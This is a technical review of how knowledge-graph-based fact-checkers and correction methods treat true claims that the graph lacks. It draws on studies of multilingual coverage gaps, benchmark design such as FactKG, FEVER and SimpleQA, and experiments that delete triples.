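A checker can also search another source when its graph does not settle a claim. The system in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) searches DBpedia first and the web only if needed. It links the names in a claim to their DBpedia entries, collects every triple directly attached to those entries, and keeps the five that seem most relevant. A language model then labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". If the label is "not enough information", the system writes three to five web queries,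 collects up to 100 snippets of text and labels the claim again using the best five.

The instructions for the DBpedia step allow the model to answer "refuted" only if a triple explicitly contradicts the claim. In one example given to the model, the claim is that Carol is Spanish, but the graph records only that she was born in Barcelona, so the right answer is "not enough information".

Kolli and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a public collection of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and labelled by hand. They used only claims labelled as supported or refuted. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge, except that in the last row a smaller model, DeBERTa, judged the web snippets.

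| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own knowledge) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |

Precision is roughly the share of the system's verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of all claims that it judged correctly. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the DBpedia step reached a verdict on about 78% of the claims and left 22% open. This is consistent with Kolli and colleagues' report that about 23% of claims went on to the web search.

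DBpedia's verdicts were the most reliable, but it left so many claims undecided that the model judged fewer claims correctly with DBpedia alone than from memory. The combined system judged about 926 of the 1,000 claims correctly, compared with 734 for DBpedia alone. The web step therefore correctly settled about 190 of the roughly 220 undecided claims, or about 86%. Web search alone was right on 91% of all claims, so the claims DBpedia could not settle may also have been somewhat harder to check on the web.

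The combination beat web search alone by less than two points. When DeBERTa judged the triples instead of GPT-4o mini, the combination's F1 was about 0.86, lower than that of web search alone. Adding a graph therefore helps only if the model judging its triples is good enough. The test also favors DBpedia, because FEVER's claims and DBpedia's facts both come from Wikipedia. The test could not have included a true claim about someone without a Wikipedia article.

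### Claims labelled "not enough information"

The web step's instructions require the model to choose "supported" or "refuted", even if the snippets are inconclusive. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot properly handle claims without enough evidence. When they included FEVER's "not enough information" claims in the test, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.2%.

They argue that many of FEVER's "not enough information" labels are wrong, because evidence exists outside the source the annotators used. To test this, they took 150 claims with that label and asked two people whether the evidence their system had found was sufficient. At least one of the two judged it sufficient for over 70% of the claims.

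That percentage does not apply to all such claims, because Kolli and colleagues drew the 150 only from cases in which their system had consistently found evidence. It also includes claims for which only one of the two people found the evidence convincing, which is a lenient standard. The two disagreed on 29% of the claims, and the published agreement figures imply that both accepted the evidence for only about 46%. Even by the stricter figure, dozens of these claims changed from unverifiable to verifiable when the source changed.

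### How many claims lie outside Wikipedia?

People wrote the claims in FEVER for a test. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured the same problem with claims made by language models. They had 13 models write long answers to questions based on Wikipedia articles, split the answers into claims, and compared each claim with the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. Annotators then checked 500 of the claims by hand and could not verify 5% of them anywhere in Wikipedia.

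Bang and colleagues count every unverifiable claim as a hallucination, which they define as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Yet they acknowledge that Wikipedia is only part of that data. Some of the 5% may therefore be true statements that a model learned elsewhere, which the benchmark still counts as hallucinations. GPT-4o did best, with 71% of its claims supported. If the 5% applied to GPT-4o, about a sixth of its unsupported claims would be ones that Wikipedia cannot settle.

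The share of claims left open is probably higher in ordinary use. Bang and colleagues took their questions from about 45,000 Wikipedia articles marked as good quality, and for the long answers they used only the better-known half of the topics. A graph would also leave more claims open than Wikipedia does, since DBpedia and Wikidata hold only a small part of what the articles contain.

Search failures were a bigger problem than gaps in Wikipedia. In 15.4% of the claims, the annotators found evidence in Wikipedia that the software had missed. The final verdict was still right in a little under half of these cases. For the claim that human hair is made of keratin, for example, the software missed the best passage, and the judging model probably relied on its own knowledge. Overall, the system's verdicts matched the annotators' 76.8% of the time. A user who sees a flag cannot tell whether the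 source lacks the fact or the search missed it.

### Why tests built from a graph miss the problem

Many researchers test graph-based checkers on FactKG (Kim, Park et al., 2023), a collection of about 108,000 claims built from DBpedia. The supported claims come from sentences that describe DBpedia triples. For example, "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft" is supported because DBpedia has a triple linking the cruise ship to the shipyard. To make a refuted claim, Kim and colleagues usually replaced one entity with another of the same type that was more than four steps away in the graph.

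These labels are mostly accurate. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 of the altered claims, and both judged 99.4% of them to be refuted. But the claims come from DBpedia, the same graph used to check them, so every true claim has its evidence there by design. A checker using the closed-world rule, which rejects whatever it cannot find, would therefore produce no false flags and do very well on FactKG, but it could still reject most true claims about a thinly covered subject.

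Some of the labels in FactKG may depend on the closed-world rule. The dataset includes claims that something exists, such as "Meyer Werft had a parent company". Kim and colleagues made the refuted ones by substituting a different relation, apparently one that the entity did not have in DBpedia. If DBpedia recorded no child for a woman who had one, the true claim that she had a child could be labelled "refuted". They limited these claims to 22 relations to avoid unrealistic sentences, but DBpedia can still be missing facts for those relations.

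FactKG also makes entity linking easy. According to *Fact or Fiction?* (2024), every claim comes with a list of the entities it mentions, all of which are in the graph. The checker therefore never has to handle a missing entry or distinguish an entity from a better-known namesake. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier graph-based methods, which often assume that a claim's entities are in the graph and so cannot be applied directly to a chatbot's free text.

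Results on FactKG therefore overstate how much a graph helps. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, tested GPT-4o mini on 300 FactKG claims and found that adding the relevant DBpedia triples raised its accuracy from 72% to 84%. When Kolli and colleagues gave the same model DBpedia triples for FEVER claims, its F1 score rose by only 2.5 points and its accuracy fell. The two tests use different claims and measures, but the gain was smaller on FEVER, where DBpedia could lack the answer.

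Training a checker on FactKG could also make it more likely to flag claims about thinly covered subjects. Upadhyay and colleagues trained simple programs on 29 features of each claim's part of the graph, such as the number of connections and the types of relation, and the best reached 67% accuracy. Claims whose part of the graph had more connections and more varied relations were more likely to be supported. A program that learned this pattern would be more likely to flag claims about people with short entries, whether or not the claims were true.

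Some newer work has the same limits. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates fresh questions from a graph and adjusts the scores for how well known each entity is. But it discards any entity that has fewer than three usable facts or lacks the statistics used to measure popularity, so the adjustment applies only to entities that the graph covers at least moderately well. *DARE*, a method published in September 2026, still defines graph-based checking as a choice between "supported" and "refuted".

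Another design deletes facts from the graph before the test. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a version for question answering, in which researchers remove triples needed for the answers and measure how well a system performs. This tests the effect of missing facts, but the researchers choose the triples at random, so every subject loses about the same share of its facts. A test for coverage bias would have to remove more facts about some groups than about others, or take its true claims from a source other than the graph.

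## Are true statements about some languages and regions flagged more often?

Checkers reject true statements more often in some languages than in others, but few studies have been able to show this because language models make more mistakes about many of the regions that reference sources cover poorly. If a checker flags many claims about Kenyan politicians, the cause may be errors by the model, gaps in the checker's sources, or both.

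A closed-world checker flags a share 1 − ac of all claims, where a is the model's accuracy and c is the reference's coverage. If it flags 40%, the model could have been right 60% of the time with a complete reference, 80% of the time with a reference that holds 75% of the facts, or every time with a reference that holds 60%. The flag rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers need another way to establish which claims are true.

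### Models know less about some regions

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked 34 language models 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as which films won a certain South African award between 2017 and 2022. Answering from memory, the models did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on those about Africa and Asia. The best model that didn't use extended reasoning scored below 37 out of 100 on a scale that penalizes both missing and invented items. When the researchers supplied the Wikipedia page containing the answer, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so the main problem was recall.

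The regional ranking rests on few questions for most regions, because 78% of the questions concern the United States. By the paper's country counts, about 285 concern Africa, and 240 of those are about South Africa or Egypt. The questions are all in English, while facts about other regions often appear mainly in local languages. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran therefore say they cannot attribute the gaps to regional knowledge alone. Each reference answer comes from a single Wikipedia table, so some of the measured model error is due to correct items that the table lacks.

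In a smaller test, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 2,000 facts from FactNet without showing it any source. It was wrong in 22% of its answers for the best-resourced languages, 36% for the middle group and 44% for the least-resourced. Missing facts cannot explain the increase, because every question came from a fact in the graph.

### What FActScore counts

Most of the evidence about the checker uses FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for English biographies. Software splits a text into atomic claims and finds relevant passages in a reference source, then a person or a language model judges whether the passages support each claim. A text's score is the share of its claims that are supported, so a biography with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 75%. A model's score is the average over its texts.

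FActScore has only two labels, so it applies the closed-world rule to any claim that the source omits. Even if the software made no errors, the score would measure ac rather than a.

These studies usually check claims against Wikipedia's text rather than a knowledge graph. They are still the nearest evidence available, because a fact missing from either source counts against a true claim, and a graph would probably leave even more true claims unsupported.

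Checkers that use Wikipedia and checkers that use Wikidata are only partly comparable. Thin coverage in Bengali Wikipedia harms a checker that reads it, but a checker that uses Wikidata has the same facts for Bengali text as for English, if it can link the names to Wikidata entries. The most relevant results for Wikidata are therefore those that compare people from different regions using one shared source.

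### The same claims judged against different sources

Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, separated the two causes by checking the same claims against different sources. They had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, 100 per model in each language. For 32 people per language, native speakers then judged the claims against the Wikipedia in that language, English Wikipedia and the whole web. The researchers treated the web verdicts as correct.

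The table compares the web with the person's article in the native Wikipedia. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published scores and agreement rates.

| Biographies | Supported by the web | Supported by the native article | True claims the article did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 97.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 90.5% | 81.9% | 10% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 97.5% | 61.2% | 38% |
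| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 82.9% | 75.3% | 9% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 69.2% | 60.9% | 13% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 82.0% | 57.8% | 31% |

GPT-4 seems to get 39% of its claims wrong in Bengali and 12% in Spanish when they are checked against the native-language article, but it is equally accurate in both languages when they are checked against the web. About 95% of the flags on its Bengali claims were mistaken.

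Flag rates also make GPT-4's Arabic biographies look more reliable than its Bengali ones, when they are less reliable. GPT-4 made more real errors in Arabic than in Bengali (9.5% against 2.5%), but checking against the native articles produced about twice as many flags in Bengali (39% against 18%).

Human annotators made these judgments, so faulty software cannot be the cause. When they could search the entire native Wikipedia instead of only the person's own article, support for GPT-4's claims rose by three points in Spanish and five in Arabic, but by less than half a point in Bengali, apparently because the missing facts were not anywhere in the Bengali edition.

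Claims about the same person tend to be missing together, so the study's 32 biographies per language are a small sample even though each contains dozens of claims. The study also uses the web to judge whether claims are true, so it counts a true claim as false if nobody has documented it online. The real number of false flags may therefore be higher, especially for obscure people.

FActScore also leaves out irrelevant texts, and annotators judged 29 of GPT-4's 100 Bengali biographies irrelevant, compared with one of the Spanish ones. GPT-4 declined to answer more often in Spanish (27 times, against three in Bengali). The irrelevant biographies mean that GPT-4 was less reliable in Bengali than its 97.5% score suggests, and flags on individual claims would not reveal this.

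### Local and international figures

Kim's team classified the 32 people in each language as popular or unpopular and as local or international. "Local" meant from a region where people speak the language or from nearby, such as South America and Spain for Spanish.

The best source depended on whom the statement was about. Spanish Wikipedia led to more accurate verdicts than English Wikipedia for popular local figures, but less accurate ones for little-known international figures. Arabic Wikipedia also did better than English Wikipedia for popular local figures, but worse for international figures in general. Bengali Wikipedia did worse than English Wikipedia in all four groups, especially for international figures.

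In the Bengali test, English Wikipedia still worked less well for local figures than for international ones. This comparison comes closest to showing how a shared graph would behave, because the language and source stay the same and only the people differ. It suggests that using the largest reference narrows the regional gap but does not close it. The finding is suggestive at best, because each of the four groups had only eight people if they were equal in size.

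### What happens when software does the judging

Automatic checkers made the gap wider. Kim and colleagues had Gemini Pro judge the same claims using eight passages from the native Wikipedia article. It rejected about 46% of the true claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies, 26% in Spanish and 22% in Arabic.

When Gemini Pro searched Google instead, those rates fell to 11%, 9% and 10%. The difference between languages almost disappeared, which is further evidence that it came largely from the source. But the wider search also let more false claims through. In Gemini Pro's own Arabic biographies, the share that passed rose from about 15% to 37%.

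GPT-4 behaved differently as a judge because it relied heavily on its own memory. When given the Wikipedia article, it accepted 92% of the claims in its own Bengali biographies, although human annotators found that the article supported only about 60%. In 100 of the 180 disagreements the researchers examined, GPT-4 had accepted a claim that the article did not support but another source did.

A strong judge can hide a gap in the reference and spare readers many false flags, but it is then no longer checking the claim against the reference. If the same model is both writer and judge, it may also accept its own mistakes. In 23 of the 180 cases, GPT-4 accepted a claim that neither the article nor other sources supported.

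### Short articles

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) investigated what makes a Wikipedia edition a poor reference. They started with English biographies of 157 people, in which annotators had already labelled the claims. They replaced English Wikipedia as the reference with articles from eight other editions, translated into English, and measured how far the automatic score moved from the human one.

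The error was close to zero with English Wikipedia, larger with French, Spanish and German, and largest with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. The error fell roughly linearly as articles got longer. The same pattern appeared in a further test covering 100 people per language who had long articles in the regional edition. The software's weaker reading of other languages cannot explain these results, because it read every article in English, but translation errors might contribute.

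Combining editions also reduced the error. A reference that pooled the Asian-language articles had an error of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than with any of those editions alone. Pooling the European editions, or all the non-English ones, brought the error close to zero.

Human labelers judged these errors against English Wikipedia, so a true fact found only in the Korean article would count as an error. Everyone in the test had an English article, so the results do not cover local politicians or musicians who appear only in a regional edition.

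The finding about length casts doubt on another result in the same paper. Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015, scored them against English Wikipedia, and found that the models were more accurate about North America and Europe. If English articles on African and Asian leaders are shorter, the scores would differ even for equally accurate biographies. The models probably were less accurate about those leaders, but this test cannot measure by how much.

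### Regions with equal shares of true statements

Another way to separate the causes is to choose statements so that the same share is true for every region. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, collected 600 statements from news reports and fact-checks, 100 from each of six regions and half of them true. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 labelled each statement as true, false or unclear. In separate tests, the models relied on memory, used a tool that fetched Wikipedia pages, or were given the news article or fact-check that established whether the statement was true.

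The models judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South, and the gap was wider when they used Wikipedia than when they relied on memory. When they were given the right article, their accuracy exceeded 98%. If that figure covers all 600 statements, they made at most 12 errors, and the gap would be four points even if all 12 concerned the Global South. The models could therefore judge statements from every region when they had the evidence. They often lacked it because Wikipedia did not contain the information or because they fetched the wrong page.

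The accuracy figures combine false flags, missed errors and "unclear" verdicts, so they do not show how many true statements the models rejected. Coelho and colleagues also count all of Asia-Pacific as part of the Global North, which may hide differences within the region.

### Checkers that read some languages badly

A checker can also fail when it has the right evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small language models professional fact-checking articles from which software had removed the conclusions. The test covered 190 claims in each of four languages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 80% accuracy in English, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian.

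When Shah had the claims translated into English, Llama's accuracy rose to 64% on the Greek claims and 51% on the Romanian ones, so much of the drop was due to the model's weaker command of those languages. The claims also differed between languages, which could account for part of the drop. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had smaller gaps, and much larger current models probably do too.

None of the claims in the data were true, so the test can measure missed errors but not false flags. It still matters for the comparison between languages, because a complete source would not remove this kind of error. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five language models on 61,500 claims in 30 languages and also found that they performed worse on underrepresented languages.

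### Why larger comparisons leave the causes mixed

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps*, extended FActScore to 19 languages, a much wider range than in Kim's study. They compared biographies written by models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families with Wikipedia pages, and found different hallucination rates in high- and low-resource languages. But this comparison cannot by itself separate the models' errors from gaps in the pages. That would also require a fuller source, or people who know which of the unsupported claims are true.

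FactNet's fact-checking benchmark is larger still, with 90,000 claims in 18 languages. Shen and colleagues generated the claims from facts in FactNet, so the benchmark, like FactKG, cannot reveal when true claims are flagged because the graph lacks the relevant facts. It also does not cover Bengali or Swahili.

Other tests with FactNet show that evidence is harder to find in smaller languages. On FEVER claims, a system that searched FactNet's passages scored 77 out of 100 overall for finding the right evidence, but 62 in mid-resource languages and 47 in the least-resourced ones. A system that searched ordinary Wikipedia passages scored lower in each case.

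FactNet's software also misses more facts in smaller languages, as described earlier, and it does worst on dates. Shen and colleagues sampled dates and other facts about time that the software had failed to match. The page did contain the fact in 22% of these cases in the best-resourced languages and 51% in the least-resourced. A checker with the same weakness would flag correct birth dates more often in small languages, even when the article states them.

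### Which facts get into the tests

A benchmark's choice of questions can hide these problems. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI released this benchmark in 2024 to test whether models answer short factual questions correctly. Each question must have a single answer that does not change.

SimpleQA lists 15,401 web addresses as sources. About 40% are English Wikipedia pages and 1% are pages on Wikipedias in other languages. Zahra and colleagues class the rest as other English-language sources. Of the 159 pages on other Wikipedias, 72 are Spanish articles on Colombian towns.

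Of the questions, 362 (8.4%) are about the Global South. But 128 of these are about Colombia, including 117 that ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Those 117 trace back to one contributor. Without Colombia, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%.

The audit examined questions and did not test any checker's verdicts. Its two raters also disagreed widely on the more interpretive parts of its scoring scheme, such as whether a question marginalizes the Global South, so the simple counts are its most reliable results. These counts show why a good score on SimpleQA is little evidence of how rarely a checker wrongly flags true statements. Every question's answer appears in a source that the question writers could find, so the test contains no true facts that such sources lack.

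Accepting only the official answer can also cause errors. For a question about when the town of Sonsón was founded, the accepted answer is the date in the official record, although the place has a history from before it became a municipality. If a graph stores only the official date, a checker could treat a true statement about an earlier settlement as a contradiction.

### The missing test for gender and nationality

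No study seems to have compared how often graph-based checkers wrongly flag true claims about women and men, or about people of different nationalities. Kronk and others have audited which people Wikidata contains. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Karnam and Mukherjee, 2025) comes closer by studying bias between the Global North and South, but in software that predicts missing links in the graph rather than software that checks claims.

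Based on the rates of missing entries reported earlier, a closed-world checker would reject roughly 55% of true claims about the women in Victorian music periodicals and 27% of those about the men. It would reject more if some existing entries lacked the claimed facts. For recent winners of American academic awards, it should show almost no gender gap. These rough forecasts could be wrong if entity linking often matched people to namesakes, whose entries might happen to support the claims.

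A direct test would draw people from lists outside the knowledge graph, such as members of national parliaments, prizewinners and people named in local newspapers, because sampling from Wikidata would leave out everyone without an entry. The lists should also supply gender and nationality. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) reports that only 74% of people in Wikidata had a country of citizenship listed, and that it is hard to tell whether the data for the rest are missing at random.

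For each person, researchers would collect true claims about the same few relations, such as birthplace, education and occupation, from official records or local-language newspapers. They would then alter some values to create an equal number of false claims. Every group would have the same share of true claims, so the writer's errors could not explain a difference in flag rates between groups.

The researchers would then run the same checker three times. In the first run, the software would link names to graph entries itself. In the second, the researchers would supply the correct entries, and comparing the two runs would show how much harm the software's linking does. For the third, they would add the missing people and facts to a copy of the graph. If the gap between groups then disappeared, coverage would be the cause. They should report false flags and missed errors separately for each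 run, under each rule for handling missing facts.

The test does not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 10% and 20%, researchers would need about 200 people per group, with one true claim about each. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, they would need about 700 per group. Testing more claims about the same people would help less than adding people, because every claim about a person with no entry fails.

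## What happens when the graph corrects the answer instead of flagging it?

When software corrects answers instead of flagging them, a gap in the graph can make a true claim disappear. Developers can build in correction by revising a finished draft, restricting what the model can write, editing the facts stored in the model, or training the model to agree with the graph.

The table shows what each method generally does with a true claim that the graph lacks. The result depends largely on whether the graph lists another value for the same relation. For example, the invented entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship but not her French citizenship, and it lists no husband.

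| Method | The graph lists no value | The graph lists a different value | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a draft | Left alone or deleted, depending on the system | Replaced by the recorded value | The final version only, unless the system shows its edits |
| Restricting generation | Never written | Never written, and the recorded value may appear instead | An answer with no sign of what the software blocked |
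| Editing stored facts | Left alone | Overwritten inside the model | Nothing |
| Rewarding agreement | Trained away if missing support costs reward | Trained away | At most, vaguer answers or more refusals |

### Revising a draft

*Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early method of this kind. In its example, a user asks for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, and ChatGPT drafts an answer giving Nicolas Chopin's birthday as June 17, 1771. The language model itself carries out the checking steps described earlier, using triples from Wikidata, then changes the date in the draft to April 15, 1771. The cycle can repeat until the answer agrees with the graph. Earlier methods looked up only the names in the question, so they would have missed Nicolas.

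If the search returns no triples, the model falls back on what it learned in training and usually leaves a true claim unchanged, but it may replace the claim if Wikidata lists a different value. In the Curie example, it would probably change "French" to "Polish", though this isn't certain because a language model makes the correction.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections. The share of ChatGPT's answers that were exactly right rose from 22% to 58% on simple questions, from 43% to 53% on complex ones, and from 18% to 33% on questions that require information from several documents. Giving ChatGPT the graph's facts before it answered already produced 54% on the simple questions, so most of that gain came from access to the facts, not the revision. On the complex questions, asking ChatGPT to reason step by step without a graph also produced 53%.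 The scores cover only final answers, so they do not measure how many correct claims the rewriting damaged.

The researchers also repeated the revision several times. The results of a rival method that searched the web tended to get worse because each search returned different evidence, while the results with Wikidata stayed about the same. The researchers consider this stability an advantage, but a stable source with a gap will also produce the same wrong correction every time.

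Later methods keep the same cycle. *Position* (2026), a review of how graphs can help language models, lists two, Re-KGR and TrustfulLLM. *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs* (Saha, 2025) shows, in a very small test, how the cycle treats missing facts when a fixed rule replaces the language model's judgment. Saha gave 20 prompts to DistilGPT-2, a small and old model, and wrote a set of triples by hand. Whenever the model's text disagreed with a triple, the program swapped in the recorded value. It corrected all seven false answers.

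Saha then removed a quarter of the triples. The program left the affected claims alone, including the false claim that the Mona Lisa is in the British Museum. With the triples in place, it had also "corrected" the true claim that the Statue of Liberty is in NYC, because the triple used "New York City". It changed "India" to "Nepal" in the claim "Mount Everest is in India", which was an improvement, but the mountain is on the border between Nepal and China, so the same rule would presumably replace "China" in a true sentence.

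Other systems delete what they cannot confirm. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) takes its evidence from Google searches, but it would handle missing evidence the same way with a knowledge graph. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. Supporting evidence raises the probability and contradicting evidence lowers it. A claim with no evidence stays at 0.5, so the system labels it "unverified" and instructs the rewriting model to omit it.

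This deletion raises the usual score for such systems, which is the share of claims that the source supports. Suppose an answer has ten claims, nine of them true, and the source supports five. Deleting the other five raises the score from 50% to 100%, although four of the deleted claims were true. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also measure recall, but they count only supported claims, so deleting a true claim that the source lacks doesn't lower recall either.

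The human evaluation covered 30 answers, which averaged 4.4 correct claims and 2.3 incorrect ones. The system fixed 67% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones. On average, it fixed about 1.5 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer. Missing evidence may not explain all the losses, because a rewrite can also drop a claim for brevity.

In another test, the team used 100 true claims from Wikidata, each with some passages that supported it and some that contradicted it. A language model judged that the rewritten claims kept their meaning in 87%, 78% or 60% of cases, depending on the model that did the rewriting. A conflicting source can lead such a system to change a true statement even when supporting evidence exists.

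Users often cannot tell that any of this has happened. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) includes a prompt for having a model revise answers with text from Wikipedia and output only the revised answer. Saha's program can trace each correction to a triple, but that helps only someone who can see its records. A reader who knows Curie's life might notice the wrong citizenship in a revised answer, but would be less likely to notice a missing sentence.

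### Restricting what the model can write

A language model writes in small pieces of text, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. In restricted generation, software blocks any piece that would not continue a fact, or a chain of connected facts, in the graph. After "Marie Curie, country of citizenship", the model could continue only with a country that her entry lists. This prevents invented facts, but it blocks true facts that are missing from the graph just as strictly. The method is a hard rule of the kind in Li and Song's proof, so it cannot avoid blocking true facts when the evidence is incomplete.

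Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, tested such a system, called graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), on questions whose answers were absent from the graph. On three existing question sets, the model Qwen3-8B answered 25.7% of the questions correctly by itself but only 7.8% with GCR.

Their other results are less clear. On a new set of one-step questions, GCR raised Qwen's score from 30% to 34% and that of another model, Granite 3.3, from 24% to 47%. On two-step questions, GCR lowered Qwen's score from 19% to 15% but raised Granite's from 14% to 19%.

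A system that could state only facts in the graph should score zero when the answer is missing from it. GCR may have done better because the software did not fully restrict its final answer, or because the model could still reach the right answer through other entries. Many of the questions ask the model to choose a category, such as a film's genre, and other films in the graph have the same genre. Abdallah and colleagues trained GCR on questions about Freebase instead of the graphs in the test, which may have lowered its scores.

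### Editing the facts stored in a model

Knowledge editing adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it answers a particular question differently, without retraining the whole model. The input is usually a triple made up of a subject, a relation and a new object, so Wikidata is a convenient source of updates. After an election, for example, a developer could take the triple that names the new president and adjust the model until it completes "The president is" with that name.

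If Wikidata lacks a fact, there is no edit to make, and the model keeps whatever it learned in training. If Wikidata lists only some of the correct answers, an edit can make the others less likely. For example, making "Polish" the model's answer to a question about Curie's citizenship makes "French" less likely, although both are true. Edits can also unintentionally change the model's answers about related facts.

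Even perfect editing would widen the accuracy gap between well-covered and thinly covered subjects. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly about each of two groups, and the developers fix every error for which the graph has the right answer. If the graph covers 90% of the facts about one group and 50% of those about the other, accuracy rises to 98% for the first and 90% for the second. The second group's error rate is then five times the first's.

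Leaving the model's version in place can also cause errors, because models' memories go out of date. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that weighs what the model remembers against the facts supplied to it. For facts such as who runs a company or a government, the system scored 16 points lower when the supplied facts were correct, partly because it sometimes chose the model's outdated answer. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4 to 32 points. The graph's version is not always better, though. The same paper notes that Wikidata has removed 76.5 million statements.

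### Training a model to agree with a graph

Developers can also use triples during training. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes one such method, KGLM, which adds triples to a model's training along with information on the types of entities and relations. This makes the facts recorded in the graph more frequent in training than the missing ones, though it does not delete anything the model learned from other text.

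Rewarding a model for agreeing with the graph goes further than correcting its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a claim that the graph supports, loses 1 point for any other claim, and gets 0 for declining to answer. If a is the share of its claims that are true and c is the share of those true claims that the graph covers, the average reward for making a claim is ac − (1 − ac), or 2ac − 1.

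A model that is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.62 on a subject with 90% coverage and −0.10 on a subject with 50% coverage. On the second subject, it does better by declining to answer, despite its 90% accuracy. Training would therefore teach it to avoid thinly covered subjects, and it would keep avoiding them after the developers disconnected the graph.

Penalizing only contradictions removes this pressure. If a claim that the graph neither supports nor contradicts earns 0, the average reward for claims about birthplaces becomes c(2a − 1), which is 0.72 for the first subject and 0.40 for the second, so answering raises the model's reward in both cases. But a false claim about a birthplace that is missing from the graph is no longer penalized, so training does less to remove errors about thinly covered people.

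### Experiments that delete triples

In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) randomly deleted a fixed share of the triples needed for each answer and asked the same questions again. One of the systems they tested was ToG, in which a language model moves from entry to entry through the graph, collecting facts. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in WebQSP and CWQ, two question collections that use Freebase.

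| Model and questions | No graph | ToG, complete graph | ToG, 40% of needed triples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, WebQSP | 76.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5, CWQ | 54.1 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4, WebQSP | 76.4 | 80.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4, CWQ | 55.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 |

With GPT-5.5, the complete graph raised the score by 7 points on one collection and 4 on the other, but the incomplete graph made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 did much worse with the incomplete graph than with none. The ToG scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from an earlier paper, so those comparisons are less exact. If the pattern holds, a graph improves a strong model's answers about well-covered subjects. On less-covered subjects, it does little for a strong model and can make a weaker model's answers worse.

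Wang, Dong and colleagues (August 2026) warn in *MissDiag* that a drop in score doesn't show what went wrong, because it combines the effects of which kind of evidence is missing, how the system responds to what remains, and how the software marks answers. They gave 13 systems the same 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant triples, and deleted up to 30% of the triples in four ways.

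Deleting triples at or near the answer lowered scores by 10 to 21 points, compared with 2 to 12 points for deleting the same share at random. When Wang and colleagues instead deleted triples around the entity named in the question, but not those attached to the answer, the effect was often small. One older system gained 24 points, probably because the extra triples had distracted it, so its score on the complete graph partly reflected how badly it handled irrelevant facts. Accepting answers with the same meaning but different wording mattered less, changing the drops by a point or less for the four models the researchers rechecked.

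The damage also depended on how much other evidence there was. For four language models that read the triples directly, deleting triples near the answer lowered scores by an average of 27 points on questions with the smallest graphs and 7 on those with the largest. Scores fell by 30 points on questions with several correct answers and 14 on questions with one. Short entries about people resemble the small graphs, so losing one fact would probably do more harm to answers about those people.

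These experiments test systems that read a graph to answer a question, so they give only indirect evidence about systems that revise drafts. The language models in *MissDiag* are also small by current standards.

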